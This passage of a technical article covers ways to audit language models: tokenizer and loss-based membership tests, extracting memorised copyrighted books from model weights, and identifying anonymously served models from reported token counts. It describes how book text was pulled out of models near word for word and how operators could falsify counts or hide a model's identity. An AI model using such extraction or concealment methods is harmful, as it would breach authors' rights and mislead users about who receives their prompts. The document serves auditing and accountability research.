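3. Compare each shadow tokenizer's remaining tokens with those of the tokenizer under study, using the Jaccard index (the number of tokens that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either).
4. Subtract the average index for the tokenizers trained without the site from the average for those trained with it. A large difference suggests that the developer used the site.

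This takes many shadow tokenizers, and the researchers used 96. Their cheaper test, frequency estimation, needs only one. For each rare token in the vocabulary, the investigator calculates

$$\frac{\text{occurrences on the site}}{\text{occurrences in all the investigator's text}} \times \left(-\log \text{ estimated frequency in the tokenizer corpus}\right)$$

The fraction is close to 1 if the token hardly occurs anywhere else, and the logarithm gives rarer tokens a higher score. The investigator estimates the token's frequency from its number, using a curve fitted to the shadow tokenizer. The site receives the score of its highest-scoring token, so a single username can decide the result.

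Tong and colleagues tested both methods on 1.68 million pages from 4,133 websites in C4, a public collection of web pages. They trained tokenizers on a random half of the sites and then tried to work out which half. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, about the size of OpenAI's, they got these results:

| Test | AUC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary overlap | 0.771 | 34.6% |
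| Frequency estimation | 0.740 | 27.9% |
| How compactly the tokenizer encodes the site | 0.509 | 0.8% |
| Similarity of merge order | 0.495 | 0.9% |

At the 1% threshold, vocabulary overlap would correctly flag about 715 of the roughly 2,070 sites used and wrongly flag about 20 of the others. Evidently, only some sites leave a trace clear enough for the test to find. Merge order reveals the mix of languages in a corpus well, but it was useless here because one website among thousands hardly changes which token pairs are most common.

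Larger sites were easier to identify. Vocabulary overlap had an AUC of 0.882 for sites with 800 to 1,200 pages and 0.747 for sites with fewer than 400.

These figures are probably better than an auditor would get from a commercial tokenizer, because the shadow tokenizers were trained on text from the same pool of websites as the target tokenizers, which an auditor can't arrange. When the researchers trained the target tokenizer on the Pile and took their comparison text from C4, the AUC for vocabulary overlap barely changed, at 0.757, but the true-positive rate at 1% false positives fell to 21%. The same rate for frequency estimation fell to 13%.

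The size of the corpus matters too. In another experiment, the researchers put an invented five-letter string into a single document 40 times, and both tests identified such documents perfectly. Forty occurrences were enough because the corpus was only about 840,000 pages. A string needs more occurrences to enter a vocabulary built on far more text, so a site of a few hundred pages may have no effect. Tong and colleagues checked that their tokenizers compress text about as well as commercial ones, but this doesn't show that a single website has as much influence on a commercial vocabulary. They couldn't measure their error rates on any commercial tokenizer, because nobody outside the companies knows which data was used to build it.

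### Rare strings and the threshold model

*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* explains why some tokens are so much more informative than others. In its simplified model of BPE, a string becomes a token if its count in the tokenizer corpus reaches a threshold, θ, which depends on the size of the vocabulary. If the developer used the dataset, its occurrences of the string count towards the total:

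$$\text{count in the rest of the corpus} + \text{count in the dataset} \ge \theta$$

The word "the" passes the threshold with or without any one website. A string that is common on the site but rare elsewhere may pass only with the site's help, so finding it in the vocabulary is strong evidence. To combine the evidence from many strings, the investigator adds up logarithms:

$$\Lambda = \sum_i \log \frac{P(e_i \mid \text{dataset used})}{P(e_i \mid \text{dataset not used})}$$

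Here $e_i$ indicates whether string *i* is in the vocabulary. If the strings enter independently, no other test based on which strings are present can identify more members at the same false-positive rate.

Suppose that a website has 20 unusual strings. An investigator estimates from shadow tokenizers that each one enters the vocabulary with probability 0.10 if the developer used the site and 0.02 if not, and then finds six of the 20 in the vocabulary. Each string that is present multiplies the odds that the developer used the site by 0.10/0.02, or 5. Each absent string multiplies them by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. Together they give

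$$5^6 \times \left(\frac{0.90}{0.98}\right)^{14} \approx 15{,}625 \times 0.304 \approx 4{,}700$$

The finding multiplies the odds by about 4,700. An investigator who started with odds of 1 to 1,000 would now put them at nearly 5 to 1 in favour.

This is far too high if the strings occur together. If all six come from one banner that the site repeats on every page, they will tend to enter the vocabulary together and should count as roughly one string. The shift is then only 5 × 0.304, or about 1.5 to 1. The count of six is a warning sign because, under the investigator's probabilities, the expected number is only two even if the developer used the site, and six or more would appear about 1% of the time. Tokens are never quite independent, because BPE builds long tokens out of shorter ones and all strings compete for a fixed number of places in the vocabulary.

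The researchers can't calculate the ratio exactly, because they don't know how common each string is in the rest of a hidden corpus. Their test, RTAM-Fusion, approximates it. They split the candidate dataset into tokens with the tokenizer under study and measure what share of the result consists of tokens that few shadow tokenizers have. They then compare this share with what they get from shadow tokenizers trained without the dataset, and combine several such measures into one score. They used Tong and colleagues' benchmark, with at most 20 shadow tokenizers instead of 96:

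| Vocabulary size | AUC, RTAM-Fusion | AUC, vocabulary overlap | True positives at 1% false positives, RTAM-Fusion | True positives at 1% false positives, vocabulary overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.750 | 0.693 | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| 110,000 | 0.788 | 0.718 | 25.6% | 28.8% |
| 140,000 | 0.816 | 0.736 | 27.0% | 29.7% |
| 170,000 | 0.848 | 0.761 | 32.8% | 32.5% |
| 200,000 | 0.875 | 0.771 | 36.8% | 34.6% |

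The new test's gain in AUC is large and consistent, but at the strict threshold an auditor would want, it does worse than vocabulary overlap on small vocabularies and only slightly better on the largest. Even that lead is uncertain, because the researchers took the vocabulary overlap figures from the earlier paper and didn't rerun that test on their own tokenizers.

### Pruning tokens and randomising merges

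Developers could try to remove this evidence before they publish a vocabulary, most obviously by pruning rare tokens. When Tong and colleagues removed every token that occurred fewer than 64 times in the tokenizer corpus, the AUC for vocabulary overlap fell from 0.771 to 0.717, and the true-positive rate at 1% false positives fell from 34.6% to 26.5%. Pruning made the tokenizer only slightly less efficient. On Wikipedia text, the average token shrank from 5.025 bytes to 5.000.

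*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* assumes a more capable investigator who knows which defence the developer used and adjusts the test to it. With the same pruning, RTAM-Fusion reached an AUC of 0.768. The researchers had to remove every token with fewer than 256 occurrences, about 115,000 of the 200,000, to reduce the best adjusted test's AUC to 0.591. Pruning weakened detection more at strict thresholds, where RTAM-Fusion identified only 13 to 16% of the sites used.

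Pruning falls short partly because removing a token makes the tokenizer split the string into smaller pieces, which is itself detectable. Text from a site that used the string often breaks up more than text from a similar site that didn't. Removing only the tokens most distinctive of the sites used lowered the unadjusted test's score almost to chance, at 0.548, but a test that measured the extra splitting scored 0.694.

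At 80,000 tokens, RTAM-Fusion had a higher AUC after light vocabulary pruning (0.823) than without pruning (0.750), even though pruning is meant as a defence against the test. This is probably because the researchers retuned the test for pruned tokenizers but used one fixed formula for all the unpruned ones. If so, better tuning would also improve the test's performance on ordinary vocabularies.

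Randomising the merges is an even weaker defence. The developer picks each pair to join at random, with a strong preference for frequent pairs, instead of always joining the most frequent one. The best adjusted test had an AUC of about 0.71 however much randomness the researchers added. The threshold model predicts this, because the evidence is in which strings became tokens, not in the order they were added. Tong and colleagues found that randomness could protect a tokenizer substantially only by making it much worse at compressing text.

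### Tests based on a model's loss

To find out whether a model learned from a text, an investigator can measure its loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts the text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so a low loss hints that the model was trained on the text. However, some texts, such as a list of consecutive numbers, are easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on them, so several tests try to correct for this.

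Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compared five tests on the Pythia models, which have published training data. They drew members from the training portion of the Pile and non-members from the portion that its makers had set aside for testing. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the results over the whole collection were:

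| Test | What it measures | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The loss itself | 0.513 |
| Reference | The loss minus another model's loss on the same text | 0.558 |
| Compression | The loss divided by the size of the text after compression | 0.515 |
| Min-k% | The loss on the least expected tokens only | 0.521 |
| Neighbourhood | The loss compared with that on slightly altered copies | 0.511 |

All five tests performed close to guessing. They did better on GitHub code, where the best AUC for this model was 0.69, but no test reached 0.6 on any other kind of text.

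Developers train large models on enormous amounts of text and usually show them each document about once. The researchers give these as the two main reasons a particular document is hard to detect, since one document has little effect on the weights. When they tested models that had seen the same data several times, the tests improved steadily as the number of repetitions increased.

The other reason is that documents outside the training data share text with documents in it. Duan and colleagues found that 32.5% of the seven-word runs in Wikipedia articles supposedly absent from training also occurred somewhere in the training text. For code from GitHub, the figure was 76.9%. It isn't obvious what "absent" should mean for a document when a third of it appears in the training text. The tests also failed in the opposite direction, classifying a training document as absent after a few of its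 words were changed.

### How dates inflated earlier results

Earlier studies had reported AUCs of around 0.8, but many of them took members (texts in the training data) from before the model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. Newer articles mention newer events and people, which are harder for a model to predict, so a test can separate old text from new without detecting whether the model was trained on either. Duan and colleagues found that newer non-members also share fewer phrases with the training text, which makes them easier to distinguish from members.

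An auditor can check for this problem by training a classifier on only the words in each text, without access to the model. If the classifier can separate members from non-members, the comparison is flawed. Tong and colleagues ran this check on the websites in their study and got an AUC of 0.513, which is close to chance, so differences in wording don't explain their tokenizer results. In a real dispute, a publisher might be able to provide good non-members, such as unpublished drafts by the same authors from the same years.

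### Reference models and pooled documents

The weak results left open whether loss tests were badly designed or whether large models retain little evidence about individual texts. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one of the strongest known methods, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). In LiRA, which resembles the use of shadow tokenizers, the investigator trains many reference models, some with the text in question and some without, and checks which group's losses on that text are closer to the loss of the model under study.

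With 128 reference models for each test, the AUC was above chance but never reached 0.7 in normal training. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with about a billion, with no steady trend in between. Repeating the data again made a large difference. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers trained it twice on half the dataset.

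No auditor could run this test on a large model. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor hours to train gpt-oss-120b, so training 128 reference models of that size would take about 270 million. The auditor would also need a good substitute for OpenAI's training text. By contrast, Tong and colleagues could train a shadow tokenizer in about a minute and a half. The results of Hayes and colleagues are more useful as a guide to how well tests that need less computation can perform. If someone reports a much higher AUC than theirs on single passages, for a model trained on each passage once, the comparison is probably flawed.

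Pooling many passages is more promising. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on large language models, but only when investigators test multiple documents together. They combine paragraph scores into one score for a document or collection. In a rough calculation, if scores follow a bell curve and a test has an AUC of 0.55 on single paragraphs, averaging the scores of 100 independent paragraphs raises the AUC to about 0.90.

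Pooling also magnifies every other difference between the groups. If the publisher's articles are slightly older than the comparison articles, the effect of age grows with the number of paragraphs, just as the effect of training does. A pooled test on badly matched texts can therefore give a wrong result with high statistical confidence.

### Extracting memorised text

The most convincing evidence comes from extraction, which means getting the model to write out a passage it has memorised, that is, encoded in its weights in some form. The usual method is to give the model the start of the passage and see whether it continues word for word.

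With open weights, the investigator doesn't have to generate anything. The weights give the probability of each token, and multiplying these gives the probability that the model would write the exact continuation:

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{50} P(\text{token } t \mid \text{all earlier text})$$

For ordinary prose, *p* is tiny. Even if the model gave each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, *p* would be only about 0.5%, and a model can rarely predict the next word with that much confidence in a novel it hasn't seen.

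Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this to 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used. They chose half of the books at random. The other half included popular and obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

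For each book, the researchers took a window of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with the other 50. They then moved the window forward ten characters and repeated this to the end of the book, which takes about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation.

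The results below use stricter thresholds and cover the first Harry Potter book and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both.

| Model | Harry Potter, *p* at least 1% | Harry Potter, *p* at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, *p* at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
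| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of Harry Potter and George Orwell's *1984*, and much more of some books than other companies' models of similar size. At the 0.1% threshold, its coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49%, compared with 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek's first 67-billion-parameter model. Most models had memorised hardly anything from most of the books. Averages hide this variation, since only about 0.6% of passages in a random sample from Books3 were extractable even from Llama 3.1 70B.

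The researchers also recovered Harry Potter as continuous text. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and kept feeding its output back in as the prompt. The only other text they supplied was the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The differences were mostly in formatting and spelling, such as "Mom" for "Mum".

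Extraction also works on some closed models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting two whole books nearly word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in tests of fourteen books.

### Ruling out chance

An extraction is evidence of training only if a model that hadn't seen the text would be very unlikely to write it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues checked this with four books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1% threshold. For one of the novels, the highest probability among about 62,000 passages was around one in 10 quadrillion.

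They also tried to extract Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from Microsoft's Phi-4, which wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books. They could extract only four short stretches, including passages from the King James Bible and a quotation from a Barack Obama speech. Phi-4 had almost certainly learned these from other sources. Extracting a famous line therefore shows that the line was in the training text, but not that the book was. To show that a developer used a book, an auditor needs to extract passages that are hard to find anywhere else, preferably from many parts of the book. Even then, the auditor can't tell whether the text came from Books3 or from another copy.

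Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn this kind of check into a test whose false-positive rate the investigator chooses in advance. The investigator scores the candidate passage and a set of controls, which are similar passages that the model can't have seen. With 999 controls, a candidate that outscores all of them passes at a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, provided that an unseen candidate would be equally likely to have any rank.

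Researchers tested whether OLMo 2 32B, whose training text is public, could continue 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training period and 5,000 from articles dated after it. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the older passages and 1.8% of the newer ones. An investigator who tested only the older passages and took every match as proof would therefore be wrong about roughly a quarter of the matches. With 50 tokens, the figures fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one apparent false positive turned out to be text the model had seen. When the researchers used exact probabilities and set the false-positive rate at about 0.1%, they could identify fewer than 3% of the older passages.

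All the controls are newer than the candidates, so this test shares some of the weakness that Duan and colleagues found in earlier work. Differences in date could explain part of the gap for ten-token matches, but they can hardly explain why a model assigns a probability of 50% to a 50-token passage from one novel and no more than one in a quadrillion to any passage from a newer novel.

For whole books, the same researchers used a newer book by each author as the control. They removed passages that quoted older text, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in a recent Hunger Games novel, and set the threshold at the highest probability among the remaining passages. For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, far below the earlier study's 0.1%. By this standard, the share of the text that the model had memorised was 31.3% for Coates's book, 53.3% for *The Hunger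 Games* and 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code*. They found effectively no memorisation of *Killer Instinct*.

Each of these thresholds depends on a single control book, so the false-positive rate is unknown, and passages just above the threshold are weak evidence. When the threshold was raised 100,000-fold, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* was still above it. Most of this text would never appear in practice. The researchers estimate that a user could extract 12.3% of the book word for word with 100,000 attempts per passage.

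### Matches that are too short

The usual standard for extraction is a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, explains what can go wrong with much shorter matches. The paper criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported recovering up to 85 to 90% of some copyrighted books from fine-tuned models.

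In that paper, the researchers divided each book into excerpts and gave the model a detailed summary of each one. They had it write 100 versions of every excerpt, producing about 100 times as much text as the book. They counted every run of five words that also appeared anywhere in the book. A phrase like "two cups on the table" would count, although any competent writer might produce it. The summaries could also give away some of the wording, and they followed the order of the original sentences. The researchers removed five-word phrases that appeared in the prompt, but they reported no tests on books that the models hadn't seen, so nobody can tell how much of the 85 to 90% is coincidence.

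The same paper also found unbroken matches of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction. The dispute is about how much of each book the models had memorised. This matters in practice because people involved in current or planned copyright lawsuits have asked Cooper about citing the larger figures.

### When extraction fails

A failed extraction is almost no evidence of whether a text was in the training data, because a model can be trained on a text without memorising it. *Sandman Slim* was in the training data of all three models in the table above, yet less than half a per cent of it could be recovered from any of them. Pythia's developers trained it on Harry Potter, and an auditor who tried to extract the book from Pythia 12B would also recover almost none of it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains for lawyers that successful extraction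 is evidence of memorisation, but failed extraction doesn't imply that the model memorised nothing.

The result also depends on how much text the investigator supplies as a prompt. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B when they prompted it with 50 tokens of the novel, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. Requiring exact matches also misses some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that the model had no chance of reproducing exactly under the test's settings, but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five tokens changed.

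Post-training makes a failed extraction even less informative. The book studies on open weights used models that continue a text, but a model trained for conversation tends to respond to the opening of a novel instead of continuing it. OpenAI released only post-trained versions of gpt-oss. Fine-tuning can partly undo the effect, and Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT and extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. An auditor can do the same with open weights, as long as the fine-tuning data doesn't contain the text in question and the auditor runs the same procedure on comparable text that the model can't have seen.

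## Identifying an unnamed model by its tokenizer

Developers sometimes test a new model in public without saying whose it is. They usually do this on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies. Users get the model free under a code name, but they don't know who receives their prompts. The OpenRouter page for *Hunter Alpha*, one of these models, warned that the provider logged all prompts and answers.

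The developer keeps the weights and tokenizer on its own servers, but the service normally reports how many tokens each request used. An investigator can compare these counts with the counts that other tokenizers produce for the same text, using tokenizers that developers have published with their earlier open-weight models.

### Counting tokens from outside

The reported count usually includes text the user never sees, such as the system prompt, the instructions an operator puts before the conversation. The investigator removes this hidden text from the count by subtracting the count for one message from the count for a longer one. The blog post *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) gives an invented example in which the reported count is 2,014 tokens for "Hello" and 2,018 for "Hello elephant". The hidden text is the same both times, so "elephant" takes four tokens. The investigator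 then runs the same word through public tokenizers on an ordinary computer and looks for those that also split it into four.

Many tokenizers will split any one word the same way, so the investigator needs strings that they tend to split differently, such as long numbers, Russian or Chinese text, web addresses and emojis. Special tokens are particularly useful because a tokenizer that reserves a marker for the start of a text counts it as one token, while others break it into ordinary pieces.

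In another version of the test, the investigator sends the same text to the unnamed model and to a named candidate. This works even if the candidate's tokenizer is secret, as long as its service reports counts. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, sets out the reasoning. Suppose that services A and B share a tokenizer, which turns a text *x* into $T(x)$ tokens, and that they add the hidden texts $s_A$ and $s_B$ to every request. For any user text *u*,

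$$\text{count}_A(u) - \text{count}_B(u) = [T(s_A) + T(u)] - [T(s_B) + T(u)] = T(s_A) - T(s_B)$$

If the tokenizers are the same, the user's text adds the same number of tokens to both counts, so the difference between the counts should be the same for a short question and a long essay. If the difference varies, the tokenizers differ, the hidden text changes between requests, or one of the services misreports its counts. A constant difference doesn't prove that the tokenizers are the same, but a coincidence becomes less likely as the investigator tries longer and more varied texts.

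### Pony Alpha

Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 6 February 2026. davedean suspected that it was GLM-5, the next model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, and compared its counts for 17 strings with four public tokenizers. These are some of the results:

| String | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello, world!" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
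| 123456789012345 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| "Привет мир" ("hello world" in Russian) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| A common end-of-text marker | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Two markers that open a text in GLM models | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Llama, horse and unicorn emojis | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Matches out of 17 | | 16 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

The totals overstate how closely the other tokenizers matched, because all four gave the same count for six of the strings, including "Hello, world!". On the remaining 11, GLM-4 matched ten, Qwen2.5 matched five, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 matched four each.

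In the test, Pony Alpha's tokenizer differed from GLM-4's only on the emoji string, which took seven tokens instead of nine. The blogger suggested that Zhipu had slightly updated the tokenizer, which would fit a new model better than a retrained GLM-4. That was sensible, but the test included only one GLM tokenizer, so it couldn't show whether the change was new or had arrived with some model between GLM-4 and GLM-5.

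The counts also could not show that the model was GLM-5. As davedean acknowledged, the method identifies a family of tokenizers, and a hypothetical GLM-4.8 would probably have given the same counts. The version number came from reports that GLM-5 was due that month. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026) reports that other people had guessed DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.2 or a version of Claude, and that Pony Alpha called itself GLM in reply to certain prompts. Pony Alpha turned out to be an early version of GLM-5, which Z.ai released on 11 February.

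### Ox Alpha

The next well-known case, Ox Alpha, was harder because users could not get the model to identify itself. It appeared on 20 August 2026, and Xi reports that about 300 attempts produced no credible answer. No developer had claimed it by 25 August, when Euronews' *Ox Alpha* (2026) described it as a model "no one will admit to making".

By then, token counts had already pointed to Z.ai. An investigator named Shrey, who sent Ox Alpha more than 600 requests, first noticed that its counts exceeded those of GLM models by a constant amount. On 23 August, Xi compared Ox Alpha with several named models on 20 texts of different lengths. The table gives the number of extra tokens that Ox Alpha reported:

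| Compared with | Three short texts | All texts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 75 | 75 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| Hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 5 |

On short texts, Step 3.7 Flash matched just as well as the GLM models. Most tokenizers produce similar counts for a short question, so agreement there is often a coincidence. Only the GLM models kept the same difference in token count on long Chinese and English texts.

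On 26 August, Z.ai announced that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash and released the weights (TechNode, *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights*, 2026). The next day, Xi sent four of the earlier texts to the named model, and each used 75 fewer tokens than it had on Ox Alpha. A short Chinese question went from 102 tokens to 27, and a long Chinese text from 198 to 123. The named model's replies also readily identified it as Z.ai's. The 75 missing tokens may have been an instruction to keep the code name, although nobody outside the company has seen them.

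The Ox Alpha test is good evidence for the method, but it is only one case. Xi kept dated measurements from before the announcement but didn't publish a prediction, so readers have to trust that the logs are what he says they are.

### Same vocabulary, same weights, same operator

A match in token counts is evidence that two services use the same vocabulary. Claims that they run the same weights, or that the same company operates both, need separate evidence, as the case of Ox Alpha shows.

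The constant difference of 75 tokens was strong evidence that Ox Alpha shared a vocabulary with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A separate study, *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026), supports this. It sent 30 texts to GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.2, repeated the test twice, and found a constant difference every time.

Yet GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.2 can't have the same weights. GLM-5.3-Flash has a new architecture and 320 billion parameters, half as many as GLM-5.2, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). An investigator couldn't have determined from token counts which of Z.ai's models the code name referred to, or whether it was a new one.

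To narrow this down, Xi compared the specifications that OpenRouter lists for each model. Of 422 models, 48 had the same maximum input length as Ox Alpha, six of those also had the same maximum output, and three of those six had the same reasoning settings. The three appear to have been Ox Alpha itself, GLM-5.3 and an entry called "glm-latest". Xi then filtered for models that accept images and video, which left one. That entry was probably Ox Alpha, since Xi notes that its public counterpart didn't list video, although he presents the result as narrowing 422 candidates to one. The listings therefore pointed to GLM-5.3 and not to the Flash version, which wasn't public yet. Questions about recent events worked less well and led Shrey's investigation to the older GLM-5.

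The best evidence about the weights is Z.ai's own announcement. OpenRouter removed Ox Alpha after the announcement, so outsiders can compare the released weights only with saved answers from Ox Alpha. Z.ai could have changed the model between the test and the release, and it did at least raise the listed input limit from 1,048,576 tokens to 1,310,720.

Token counts are even weaker evidence about the operator, because any company that hosts a GLM model has to use its tokenizer. Server error messages can help, since their wording and format often differ between companies' systems. Xi recommends checking them, but they aren't among the three kinds of evidence he gives for Ox Alpha. Even a distinctive message identifies only the server that produced it, which might belong to a hosting company rather than the developer.

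OpenRouter listed Ox Alpha as developed and operated by a single anonymous provider. According to Yicai Global, Z.ai later said that it had developed the model and had served all requests during the test on Chinese-made chips. For most users, the operator's identity matters more than the model's vocabulary, because the operator receives their prompts. OpenRouter's users put 23.2 trillion tokens through Ox Alpha in a week without knowing who operated it.

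### Composer 2

Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 as its own coding model, but the weights came from another company. Within hours, a developer called Fynn intercepted the tool's network traffic and found that the model's internal name included "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" is a common abbreviation for reinforcement learning. VentureBeat reports that Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it again.

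Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have said so at launch, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Another executive said about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Composer 2's weights therefore derive from Kimi K2.5's but differ from them.

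Composer 2's internal name was better evidence that it was built on Kimi K2.5 than a tokenizer match could have been. Even if the two models split every string identically, Cursor might have copied only the public vocabulary and trained its own weights from scratch. The name indicated both the starting model and the kind of training that followed. But Cursor could have changed the name at any time, and only the company's admission settled the matter. An investigator who has both models' weights can test descent directly by comparing them.

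Cursor was allowed to build on Kimi K2.5, whose modified MIT licence permits commercial use. It was unclear whether Cursor had given Moonshot the credit that the licence requires, and VentureBeat suggests that at first it may not have. Moonshot responded warmly in public, saying that Cursor was using the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. Whether Cursor met the credit requirement may depend on the terms of that partnership. An auditor can't determine from a tokenizer test whether a company has permission to use a model.

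### Hunter Alpha

Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026, and many people decided it was DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model they had been expecting for months. In Reuters' tests, it described itself as a Chinese model trained mainly in Chinese, according to TechCentral's *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026). It accepted up to a million tokens of input, as rumours said DeepSeek V4 would. The Express Tribune (2026) quotes an engineer, Daniel Dewhurst, who thought the way it reasoned was probably the strongest sign, because "reasoning style is hard to disguise".

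Hunter Alpha was in fact an early version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* reported the correction, and OpenRouter now says the same on the model's page. Xi also quotes Xiaomi's release material, which describes Hunter Alpha as an early anonymous version of the model.

Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests of AI models, doubted the DeepSeek theory before the correction. He cited differences from DeepSeek's existing models in architecture and in what The Express Tribune calls "token-related behaviour". If that vague phrase refers to token counts, the tokenizer evidence correctly counted against DeepSeek, while the reasoning style misled people. The evidence would still have been only moderately strong, because DeepSeek could have built a new tokenizer for V4. To identify Xiaomi from the tokenizer, an investigator would have needed to compare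 it with a known Xiaomi tokenizer that the company was still using.

### Shared vocabularies

Token counts can't distinguish between companies that use the same published vocabulary. If Stability AI had released StableLM-2, which uses GPT-4's vocabulary, under a code name, a test like the one for Pony Alpha might well have pointed to OpenAI. The method is most informative about developers like Z.ai that have their own tokenizer, provided no other company has built a model on their open weights.

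Models from the same developer can also fail to match. Chen measured how often this happens using 24 pairs of models on OpenRouter, 12 within the same family and 12 across families. Each pair's score was the share of the 30 texts that produced the most common difference in token counts, so a constant difference scored 1.

Chen used 12 pairs to choose a threshold of 0.725, which perfectly separated the related pairs from the unrelated ones, then tried it on the other 12. Only six of the new pairs returned enough counts to score. The test correctly rejected both unrelated pairs but missed two of the four related ones. The missed pairs were two versions of Qwen3.8, which scored 0.54, and two of DeepSeek V4, which scored 0.43. One unrelated pair in the first group had scored 0.53.

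Xi's rule that the difference must never vary would have missed even more related pairs. Three of the six related pairs in Chen's first group scored below 1, although all of them passed the looser threshold. Chen doesn't know why the counts varied. The developers may have changed the tokenizer, or OpenRouter may have sent requests to providers that format the conversation differently. Varying counts are therefore weak evidence that two models come from different developers. Six scored pairs are also too few for a useful error rate.

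### Missing and altered counts

Some services don't report token counts. In Chen's study, 157 otherwise successful responses lacked them, including every response from one of Google's Gemini models. Xi had the same problem with Big Pickle, which had been available anonymously on the coding platform OpenCode for over eight months. He could say only that its listed input limit fitted GLM-5 or GLM-5.1, and he rated his confidence as low to medium. Debenedetti and colleagues don't need reported counts because they pad a prompt until the model can no longer repeat a colour it was given, but their method takes far more queries.

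An operator can also falsify the counts. Xi simulated this by serving a Kimi model under the name GLM-5.3 and replacing its counts with GLM's, so that they matched perfectly. The deception failed only because the model's answer identified it as Kimi when asked, and a more careful operator could have suppressed that answer.

Investigators therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on counts. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models by their answers to requests such as "Name a sound. Reply with one word only." Models tend to give different answers, and with 40 of them the method picked the right model from 94 candidates 92.5% of the time. Parikh then checked 96 services on OpenRouter that offered open-weight models under their real names, and the answers matched the advertised model for 92 of them.

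One exception was a service that claimed to run Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers matched those of Google's Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. The model's output also identified it as Gemma 4, and its token counts matched Gemma 4's.

In follow-up tests with three messages, the service charged for three, four and three tokens more than genuine Maverick services. An investigator who saw only those figures and allowed for an error of one token could have wrongly concluded that the service used Maverick's tokenizer and added a short hidden prompt. The risk of this mistake supports using Xi's strict rule, even though the rule rejects some true matches.

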